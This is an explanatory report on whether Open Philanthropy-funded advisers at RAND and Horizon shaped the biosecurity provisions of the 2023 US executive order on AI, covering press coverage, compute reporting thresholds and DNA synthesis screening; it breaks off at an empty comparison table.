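# Philanthropic funding and the biosecurity provisions of the 2023 US executive order on AI

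## Who and what are involved in the dispute?

Executive Order 14110 ("the order") was President Joe Biden's main directive on artificial intelligence (AI). Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its biology provisions, most of them in Section 4, covered the risk that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, AI models trained on biological sequences, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

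In the weeks around the signing of the order, the news outlet Politico published two articles about the people who advise Washington on AI and about Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds many of them. According to Lazzaro's (2023) Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, the first reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to VentureBeat, the second traced requirements in the order to researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Critics thought a rich donor's network was writing public policy, but RAND staff considered this normal work for a think tank.

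### Why AI became a biosecurity question

Biosecurity is the protection of people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms, including those released on purpose. Two kinds of AI system raised concern in 2023. One kind was chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject and so might help a novice who intends harm but lacks the training. Specialists call this help "uplift", meaning how much better a person can do a harmful task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. A chatbot that only repeats a textbook therefore gives very little uplift to anyone who can find the textbook.

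Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and then predict or design molecules. They are of little use to a beginner, but the worry is that an expert might use them to design something more dangerous than anything found in nature. The same techniques also have large benefits, some of which Open Philanthropy has funded. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, lists its support for Nobel Prize-winning research on protein design among its successes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

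A genetic sequence has to be turned into physical material before it can infect anybody, and laboratories often buy custom DNA and RNA from commercial makers. This explains the interest in nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which makers check both the order and the customer's identity.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, based on powers granted by the Constitution or an act of Congress. It can set deadlines, commission reports and guidance, and direct how departments use their authority. It cannot appropriate money or create a crime, and it can place duties on private companies only where a statute allows it.

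The official text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), shows some of these limits in its definition of "agency", which leaves out the independent regulatory agencies. The order also told officials to consider, where feasible, the views of industry, universities, civil society and labour unions. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" recurs throughout the dispute. The term covers large, general AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition's first example, which reflects the worry about novices, is a model that would substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

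Executive orders are also easy to undo, since a new president can withdraw a predecessor's order without Congress's approval. Trump withdrew the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

### The foundation and the movement

Open Philanthropy drew most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures publishes entries for gifts that Open Philanthropy made, so the same gift can appear under either name. Open Philanthropy has given more than $4 billion since 2014, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community among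 the beneficiaries.

The foundation and its main donor also had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Moskovitz was a major investor in the first funding round of a rival, Anthropic, in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies" in a letter to RAND that the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). His description reverses the relationship, since the reported money went from the foundation and its donor to the companies. The more serious complaint is that an investor in Anthropic may still gain from rules that suit the company.

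Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes preventing global catastrophes, including engineered pandemics and disasters from advanced AI, so its interests include risks that combine biology with AI. By late 2023, the movement also had a poor reputation with much of the press, partly because its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

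The label is loose. VentureBeat counted a profile on a movement website, a talk at a security event with effective altruist funding, and a book club as connections. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher whom the outlet named, replied that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. If he is right, such a connection is weak evidence of whose interests a person serves.

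### RAND, CSET and Horizon

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that was founded in 1948 and has worked for the US government ever since. It runs four federally funded research and development centres, which are independent bodies that do research for the government and advise its leaders. Government agencies and other public and nonprofit sponsors fund most of its research, and RAND's *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors in total. Philanthropy pays for research on questions that RAND considers too big, too complex or too new for its clients.

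Accounts of RAND's role in drafting the order tend to treat two of its centres as one. Jeff Alstott's Center for Technology and Security Policy works on technology competition and risk. The Meselson Center, directed by Nevo, works on biological threats, including DNA synthesis screening and the overlap between AI and biology, and Open Philanthropy was among its funders. Nevo told VentureBeat that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or had known of it, though he thought their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it other than the security rules.

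The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened with a five-year grant from Open Philanthropy. The funder's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates the grant to January 2019. CSET matters mostly because of its former staff. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House, and Ben Buchanan, one of its senior researchers, followed him there to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner, which obtained the documents on Buchanan's appointment, focuses on his part in restricting chip exports to China. That policy is separate from the biology provisions, but both face the same charge of donor influence.

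A third CSET alumnus, Remco Zwetsloot, co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and funds them for a year or two in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and supported its 2022 class, as Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy filed that first fellowship under both biosecurity and AI risk. Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions and that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. Some agency placements depend on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets people from universities, nonprofits and other organisations work temporarily for the federal government.

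### Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott

Matheny's career has involved nearly every institution in the dispute. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), from a congressional hearing that June, lists him as director of the intelligence community's advanced research agency, founding director of CSET, leader of White House policy on technology and national security, and president of RAND from July 2022. He was still RAND's president in October 2026, according to a RAND press release (2026). The biography also lists a master's degree in public health and a job at the Center for Biosecurity, both before he joined the research agency, so his interest in biological risk began long before Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND.

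Critics cite two other positions he held. In 2023 he belonged to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who can choose part of its board. VentureBeat reported that his term would end on 31 December 2023, but Cruz still listed him as a member in September 2024. Cruz also listed him as a member of Horizon's board. The Washington Examiner's undated article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* instead describes him as having been on Horizon's advisory board "at one point".

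Alstott is less well known but perhaps more important to the order itself. He is the founding director of his RAND centre and a senior information scientist there. Before that he worked on technology and national security at the National Security Council and in the White House science office, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a conference biography. He and Matheny worked together in both places before moving to RAND in 2022. Both men therefore knew the offices that were preparing the order, though neither was a White House official at the time.

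### The order of events

- January 2019: Open Philanthropy's grant launches CSET under Matheny.
- July 2022: Matheny becomes president of RAND.
- April 2023: Open Philanthropy makes a gift to RAND for Matheny to spend at his discretion, which he assigns to technology policy training and research, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.
- 19 September 2023: Alstott testifies to a Senate subcommittee on advanced technologies and national security.
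- 13 October 2023: Politico publishes *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*. The title and date appear in a letter from Cruz to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released.
- October 2023: RAND receives a second and larger gift, again at Matheny's discretion.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order.
- 16 December 2023: Politico publishes *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*, to use the date in Cruz's letter to RAND. By 27 December the House science committee has written to the federal standards institute, NIST, with concerns about RAND's influence there, as DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports.
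- July 2024: Cruz asks four agencies about AI staff on outside salaries, an inquiry that he announces in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.
- 13 September 2024: Cruz writes to Matheny and asks for a detailed account of RAND's part in the order.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order. A further order, in the Federal Register (2025) of 31 January, tells officials to review everything that agencies did under it.
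- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.

The October 2023 gift and the executive order both date from late that month, but the gift's listed uses do not suggest that it led to the order. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists them as policy training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. The April gift is more relevant to the suspicion that money shaped the drafting, because it came early enough to have influenced it.

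### Three questions in one dispute

RAND has never claimed that it was uninvolved in the order, and the disagreement is about how much influence it had. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday, in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), described doing research and sharing it as RAND's purpose. In his letter, Cruz repeats Politico's report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, above all for Section 4, and writes that a RAND spokesperson spoke only of initial recommendations on some provisions. Even if a RAND proposal closely matched the final text, officials might have written the same thing without it. Nevo made this point about the order's rules on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House had already covered such protection months before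 RAND's report on the subject.

People can agree that the influence was great and still disagree about whether it was improper. The Washington Examiner quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, as calling it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. These statements could both be true, since a lawful arrangement can still give a donor's concerns more weight than they would otherwise have. The harshest charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Defenders see something closer to what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem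 and its remedies and whom governments consult.

The merits of the policy are a separate question from whether the people behind it behaved properly, and the critics disagree about them. Those in the October article, as Lazzaro quotes it, feared that a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules to restrain technology companies. Cruz objected that the order restrained companies too much, and he also alleged censorship, which has little to do with biology. Both camps cite the same reporting but want opposite things from the government, and knowing who paid whose salary cannot settle their disagreement. Whether DNA makers should have to check their customers, for example, depends on what a malicious customer could do with the product, how many such customers the checks would catch, and how much the checks would burden everyone else.

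## What did the 2023 press reports say, and what did they show?

Politico's October article was about who paid the salaries of AI advisers, many of them in Congress, and its main facts were already public. Its December article was about what RAND had done for the White House while officials were preparing the order. Outsiders could not easily check this, and the article relied on a recording and an unnamed researcher. The descriptions of both articles below come from other outlets, Senator Cruz and the people involved, not from Politico's own text.

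### The October article on funded fellows

Four days after the article appeared, Lazzaro listed in Fortune where the fellows worked. Three worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. A fourth, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of the Judiciary Committee. Others were at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service that also summarised the article, added RAND and CSET to the list.

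Anyone could have checked many of these placements. Horizon announced on social media in August 2023 that its new fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and the Daily Caller News Foundation cites Horizon's website for the previous job of Blumenthal's fellow. Open Philanthropy also published biographies of technology policy fellows, including a junior fellow in biosecurity on the think tank track. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", which is hard to reconcile with names on a public website. A fairer complaint is that few people would have known to look there, so someone who dealt with a Senate office might never have learned that a foundation was paying for one of its advisers.

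Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, did not dispute the funding in the remarks that the Daily Caller News Foundation repeats. He said that Horizon was a separate organisation, and that its founders had started the fellowship while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy, an arrangement that lasted until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He also said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

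Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, gave much the same account to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in late November. The Chronicle put Open Philanthropy's support for the 2022 class at almost $3 million. Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently from the start, and the foundation had housed it because he had no registered charity and no experience of running one. He also said Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

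Both organisations accepted that the money came from Open Philanthropy but denied that the donor directed the fellows. None of the published accounts contains evidence against the denial, although it comes from the two parties with the most reason to make it. The denial also does not rule out a subtler kind of influence, because a funder has little need to pick the fellows if it already trusts the judgement of the person who does, and Zwetsloot had got to know Open Philanthropy through CSET.

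The claim that this network was pushing Washington towards long-term risks is harder to assess, because it depends on what the fellows believed and did at work. Politico relied on critics' opinions for this claim. Zwetsloot's own examples of the fellows' projects were audits of AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and the state of biotechnology research in Russia. He presumably chose examples that suited his case, but an equity audit plainly addresses a present harm. A person close to Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism, and the newspaper noted that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The essays are stronger evidence than the anonymous statement because anyone can read them. They show that the fellows did not all think alike, though the group as a whole could still have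 leaned towards its funder's concerns.

### Did a fellow write the biology provisions?

The October article appeared 17 days before Biden signed the order, so it could not have reported on the final text. It also dealt largely with Congress, which does not write executive orders. A fellow in Senator Young's office might have influenced a bill or a hearing, but had no formal role in preparing the order.

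The fellows in federal departments were better placed, because the White House normally sends a draft order to the departments that will carry it out, and their staff can suggest changes. A fellow at Homeland Security could in principle have seen the biology provisions this way and commented on them, but neither Lazzaro nor the Daily Caller News Foundation mentions any fellow who did.

The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also listed the Department of Commerce and the White House as hosts, but did not say who had worked at the White House, when, or on what. One fellow, a data scientist, was placed at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Horizon's profile of him says he studied whether such controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology.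 His research is the closest link in the published accounts between a Horizon fellow and the subject of the order's biology provisions, but export controls are a different policy, and neither Horizon nor the newspaper connects his research with the order.

Horizon's supporters have not claimed credit for the order either. Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, recommends Horizon in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and reports that it has placed more than 50 fellows, including biosecurity experts. Its researchers, who interviewed current and former fellows and people who work in Washington policy, praise Horizon for finding good placements and consider it too early to judge the effect on the fellows' careers. They do not mention the order. This omission is only weak evidence that no fellow contributed to it. An evaluator that wanted to impress donors would have had a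 reason to mention a contribution it knew of, but after the Politico articles it would also have had a reason to keep quiet.

A fellow could also have been involved without holding a government post, by contributing to RAND's advice. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site that summarised the December article, two AI fellows with Horizon funding worked at RAND. But neither Liberty Nation nor anyone else who described the article says that they contributed to the advice.

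Ben Buchanan worked on AI policy in the White House, but he entered government in 2021, before Horizon had placed anyone, and the Washington Examiner links him to chip exports, not biology. So no report shows that a fellow or Buchanan wrote the biology provisions. The December article is the place to look for evidence that people with Open Philanthropy funding contributed to them.

### The December article on RAND

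Politico's two main sources for RAND's role were an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to Best of AI, a site that briefly summarizes news articles. A short summary is a weak source by itself, but the Washington Examiner also describes an internal meeting in October 2023 and quotes Matheny telling his staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". He said he expected the White House to issue the action the following week.

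The recording is strong evidence that Matheny said this, but weaker evidence of how much RAND did, because the head of an organisation has an incentive to tell his staff that their work matters. "Inform" is also a modest verb, which could mean that an official borrowed an idea from RAND's analyses or that RAND staff wrote whole paragraphs of the order. It is more telling that Matheny knew roughly when the order would appear, which suggests that RAND was in touch with the people preparing it.

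The claim about "substantial" written drafts goes much further. In the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz attributes the drafts to RAND's senior information scientist, a description that fits Alstott, and to other RAND staff. He cites Politico for this, so the letter is not independent confirmation. He also does not say whether the drafts came up in the recording or only in what the researcher told the reporter. This matters because the claim about the drafts is the most serious factual claim in the article, and a single unnamed person may be its only source.

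In its first replies, about sharing research and making initial recommendations, RAND did not deny taking part. In a 2025 statement to Fox News for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, a RAND spokesperson added that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, while RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis to inform it after policymakers asked for help.

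The denial that Matheny wrote any of the order is consistent with what he told his staff, since he was talking about RAND's analyses and did not claim to have drafted anything. He was RAND's president, and Open Philanthropy had given him personal discretion over its gifts. He could have set the priorities of the people who may have written parts of the order without writing any of it himself.

RAND and its critics disagree mainly about who took the initiative. The unnamed researcher quoted by Liberty Nation distinguished between helping the administration carry out its own priorities and being the first to recommend important provisions. The researcher thought RAND had done the latter, which made it an "influence operation". RAND said that policymakers had approached it. Both accounts could be accurate, because RAND could have been the first to recommend a provision while answering a request.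 An official might, for instance, ask RAND how the government could keep track of the most powerful AI models and receive a proposal that nobody in the White House had thought of. Settling the matter would require the emails between RAND and the White House, or at least dated drafts, and none of the published accounts includes them.

It is also unclear how much of this concerns biology. According to Best of AI, the provisions that RAND advanced included reporting requirements for powerful AI systems, which fitted Open Philanthropy's policy priorities. VentureBeat likewise connects RAND with the order's requirements for AI companies. Such requirements touch on biological weapons through the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. But a duty to report on a chatbot's training is separate from a rule on screening DNA orders, and VentureBeat, DailyAI, Liberty Nation and Cruz all describe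 RAND's role without mentioning DNA screening.

Section 4 is long, and an organisation could have drafted much of it without touching the biology provisions. When Cruz describes the section to Matheny, he mentions technical standards for AI safety and the reports that companies had to submit, but not biology. His statement that RAND was particularly involved in Section 4 therefore does not show that RAND wrote the clauses on pathogens or synthetic DNA. Alstott's Senate testimony from September 2023 is more useful for checking this, because it is public and readers can compare his proposals with the order line by line.

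The funding claim is the easiest part of the article to verify. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* entry for October 2023 records a gift of $10.5 million. Cruz cites the foundation's records of both the April and October gifts and gives a total of $16 million, which fits Politico's "more than $15 million" and leaves about $5.5 million for April. Politico's figure is correct, but only about a third of the money arrived early enough to have paid for much of RAND's work on the order. However, the prospect of a large gift can affect an organisation before the money arrives.

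### VentureBeat's follow-up and the reply from RAND's biology centre

VentureBeat published its follow-up a few days after Politico's December article. Its reporter had a personal reason to write it, because she had not noticed that several people in her own recent story had ties to effective altruism. That story, published the day before Politico's, was about the security of model weights and quoted Sella Nevo of RAND and the head of information security at Anthropic. The follow-up describes those ties and argues that readers ought to know about them. It adds little to Politico's account of how the order was drafted, apart from Nevo's reply.

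Nevo denied that he or his Meselson Center had been directly involved in the order or had known of it. His denial matters because RAND would probably have consulted its own biology centre if it had written the biology provisions. He also described the centre as the youngest at RAND and one of the smallest, with a handful of researchers and no public website yet. So small a group would have had limited capacity to draft government policy, although one specialist could write a paragraph on DNA screening.

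He conceded possible indirect influence only on the order's "non-security" parts, and that term is ambiguous. A clause on biological weapons would ordinarily count as a security rule, in which case he was ruling out any influence on the biology provisions. But the reporter's questions grew out of a story on protecting model weights, so "security" may well have meant the protection of computer files. The biology provisions would then be among the parts he thought his centre might have influenced. The second reading seems more likely because DNA screening was one of the centre's main subjects, but VentureBeat did not ask him which parts he meant.

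Nevo's denial covers only himself and his centre at RAND, whereas the claim about drafts was about Alstott and unnamed colleagues. The two groups had some contact, since VentureBeat lists Alstott among Nevo's co-authors on the report about model weights. Alstott could have passed on what he had learned from the biologists without telling them that he was advising on an order, which would make Nevo's statement and the December article both true. But there is no evidence that this happened, and nobody has contradicted the denial of direct involvement from Nevo, RAND's own specialist in the subject.

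In the remarks VentureBeat printed, Nevo objected to the "conspiratorial tone" of Politico's article but did not identify a factual error in it. He said that RAND had been providing research and analysis to policymakers for decades. That is a fair description of what RAND does, but it does not address the objection of critics who accept that think tanks advise governments and are concerned about who was paying for this particular advice.

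### How later accounts changed the story

Other writers gave RAND a larger role when they retold the story. On 16 December DailyAI quoted the RAND spokesman on sharing research and then added, in its own words, that the work had included "drafting the final documents". A hurried reader would think the spokesman had admitted this. Even Cruz, who had good reason to present RAND's role as large, wrote only of drafts that helped the White House. DailyAI also described Open Philanthropy's gifts as both discretionary and earmarked for AI and biosecurity projects, but according to the foundation's records, Matheny decided how to spend them.

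Liberty Nation wrote that critics accused the administration of relying "predominately on one tech company". RAND is a think tank and does not sell AI. "Predominately" is also unsupported, because none of these accounts compares RAND's advice with what the White House received from companies, universities or its own staff. The site also wrote that the reporting requirements nearly duplicated Open Philanthropy's "privacy priorities". This looks like a slip for "policy priorities", the phrase in Best of AI's summary, and it misrepresents the requirements' purpose.

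Cruz told Matheny that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped to draft it. Cruz seems to mean the October meeting, since he cites Politico's article and the timing matches. If so, Matheny was speaking to his own staff rather than in public, and the Washington Examiner quotes him as saying that RAND's analyses had informed the order, not that RAND had helped to draft it.

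The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* later described the order as "heavily shaped" by RAND and put Open Philanthropy's funding at $25 million. That sum may include gifts from other years, but mentioning it alongside the order makes it seem that much more money was involved than the $16 million in Cruz's letter.

Fox News wrote that the order mirrored many goals of effective altruism. Its example was a line in the order about needing to reduce AI's substantial risks to enjoy its benefits, which almost anyone who favours some regulation could have written. Fox News had stronger evidence in a speech that Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum in 2017. He encouraged effective altruists to take government jobs and said that even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence. He also recommended advising the government from outside, through think tanks or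 as contractors with expertise in fields such as biology.

The speech is good evidence that Matheny wanted like-minded people in and around government, and he gave it years before anyone accused him of this. It is not evidence of who drafted the executive order six years later. In the Fox News article, an unnamed former Defense Department official claimed that Matheny had since acted on every part of the plan, but the article does not identify anyone he placed. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny believes policy needs a wide range of views and backgrounds and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

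By late 2025 the accusation had expanded from fellows and drafts to include public opinion. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had alleged that Open Philanthropy bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He pointed to a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The foundation said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks and realising the benefits. China and the United States differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's spending, so the poll cannot show what effect the spending had.

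## What did the executive order require on biology, and whose proposals does it follow?

Most of the order's biology provisions directed federal officials to commission studies, build tests and write a framework for DNA screening. The order directly required AI companies to report on their largest models, and scientists with federal grants would have to buy DNA from makers that screen orders. Section 4 did not make it illegal to sell DNA without checking the buyer.

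In a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Senator Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had given to Congress in his testimony of 19 September 2023. The order and the testimony overlap, and at one point use the same number, but Section 4 of the order weakened most of Alstott's proposals and omitted one. Some of the order's biology provisions were not among his recommendations, and others resemble older federal guidance or promises that AI companies had already made.

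### What AI companies had to report

The White House's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to. A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

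The standards institute NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to include in their reports the results of any tests of whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. The clause covered testing that a company "has conducted", so it did not require anyone to run new tests. It also gave the government no power to stop a release.

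Besides being large and dangerously capable, a dual-use foundation model had to be trained on "broad data", generally without human labels, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. Models with safeguards still met the definition, so a company could not avoid the duty by training its chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens. This was presumably because users sometimes get around such refusals and someone who stole the weights could remove them.

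Nobody can know how well a model will perform at dangerous tasks before it exists, so the order also set a temporary test based on computing power. The reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The Secretary of Commerce could replace both numbers after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order does not explain the gap, but biological models tend to be far smaller than chatbots, and the higher threshold alone would have missed them.

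### How large is 10²³ operations?

Engineers commonly estimate the computation needed to train a model of this kind with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is one unit of data, which for a protein model is usually one amino acid. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly four more, for a total of about six.

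Training a hypothetical protein model with 10 billion parameters that processes 1 trillion amino acids would take an estimated 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², operations. This is 60% of the biological threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. Doubling the training data would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²³, and the developer would have had to report it. Every token the model processes counts, including repeats, so training for longer on the same proteins would have the same effect. A chatbot trained with that many operations would still fall under the general threshold, which is more than 800 times higher.

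Two parts of the order are also hard to reconcile when applied to the imaginary model. A dual-use foundation model must be trained on broad data and have at least "tens of billions" of parameters. The imaginary model has only 10 billion, and a collection of proteins is hardly broad data. Yet the temporary test applied to "any model" above the threshold. The drafters presumably wanted reports on large biological models, since the lower threshold would otherwise have had little purpose, but a biotechnology company could have argued that the order did not require them.

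The duty to report models applied only to companies, while the duty to report large computing clusters also covered individuals and other organisations. A university laboratory that trained the same protein model would apparently not have had to report it, although academic scientists build many biological design tools.

The order made a computing cluster reportable if it had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre. At full speed, such a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations but less than 17 minutes to perform 10²³, the reporting threshold for biological models. Real training is slower than the theoretical maximum, but even a machine with a hundredth of that capacity could reach the biological threshold in a few days. Developers could therefore train a reportable biological model on a computer far below the reporting threshold for clusters.

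Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. A large model of plant proteins could cross the threshold, while a small model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses might stay below it. The order's list of definitions does not include "primarily" or "biological sequence data", which left room for dispute about a model trained on a mixture of genomes and ordinary text.

### Studies, tests and government data

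Section 4.4 begins by ordering two studies. The first gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with a particular focus on biological ones. The department had to consult experts from AI companies, universities, outside testing organisations and the Department of Energy. It also had to report to the president on which types of model posed a risk and recommend how to regulate their training, deployment, publication or use. This was the provision most likely to lead to stricter rules, but it required only recommendations.

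The order gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to contract for the second study with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit institution that advises the government. The study was to cover how AI could increase biological risks, how it could reduce them, and what the government should do about its own data on pathogens and on the molecules that make up cells. Because the study covered benefits as well as dangers, the Academies were free to conclude that some of the worry was excessive.

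Government data mattered because biological models need a great deal of data. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that the US government owns, partly funds or contributes to many of the databases they learn from, including some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures. Section 4.7 gave a council of federal data officers 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews. Each agency then had another 180 days to review its data and begin addressing the most serious risks, such as a dataset being used to train an AI system that could help with weapons.

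The order also required two agencies to work on testing. NIST had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with biosecurity as one of two examples. The Department of Energy had to build tools to determine whether a model's output amounted to a biological, chemical or nuclear threat, and to develop guardrails against such output. All these clauses bound only the officials they named. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, accordingly classes the order as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

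Soon after Biden signed the order, CSET pointed out a gap in the studies. Existing rules restricted research that could make pathogens more dangerous, but they did not properly define how much risk was too much. Without such a standard, two groups of experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was a threat. CSET also asked whether biologists with no background in weapons would have a say, since they would bear much of the burden of any restriction on data or tools.

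### DNA screening and the power of research grants

The screening provisions were the most practical part of Section 4.4. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen what they sold. It had to set criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and keep them up to date, choose standard methods for checking orders and customers, and set up a process for reporting suspicious activity to the authorities. NIST was to work with the industry on technical specifications, secure handling of databases of dangerous sequences, and ways to check that makers did what they claimed.

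Makers that did not want to screen could have ignored encouragement alone, but the order also put pressure on them through research funding. Within 180 days of the framework's completion, federal agencies that fund the life sciences had to require, as a condition of funding, that scientists buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers or manufacturers that follow the framework. A maker could show that it did so with a signed statement. The requirement applied to the agencies and, through them, to the universities and other institutions that accept their grants. Makers could still refuse to screen, but they would lose many of their academic customers.

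CSET thought that the condition would reach most biological research but would not stop a lone attacker without a federal grant, and that only Congress could make screening universal. The gap may be a little smaller in practice, since a company that installs a screening system to keep its university customers might well use it for all customers. But an attacker needs only one maker that does not screen. Most commercial makers already belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening, so the makers outside it mattered most.

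A screening system that compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences can miss a sequence that someone has altered slightly, and a biological design tool could help with the alteration. It was also unclear whether the framework would cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it. The Department of Homeland Security was to test the screening systems for weaknesses and report the results every year. CSET noted that the framework and the consultation with industry were due within the same 180 days, which left little opportunity for companies' comments to affect the framework.

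### Did the order capture all six of Alstott's recommendations?

*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) contains four recommendations about powerful AI systems in general, followed by two about DNA. Alstott gave this testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He built on earlier testimony by Matheny but stated that the opinions were his own and not RAND's. The other witnesses listed in the committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) were Gregory Allen, from the think tank CSIS, and Dewey Murdick, the head of CSET. So Open Philanthropy had funded the employers of at least two of the witnesses.

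As evidence, Cruz tells readers in a footnote to compare the testimony with the order, but he does not match any recommendation to a clause. The table below does so for Section 4, where he says RAND was particularly involved. It also gives earlier sources, including the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Another is Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to address foreign hackers' use of American cloud computing.

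| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest clause in Section 4 | Closeness | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
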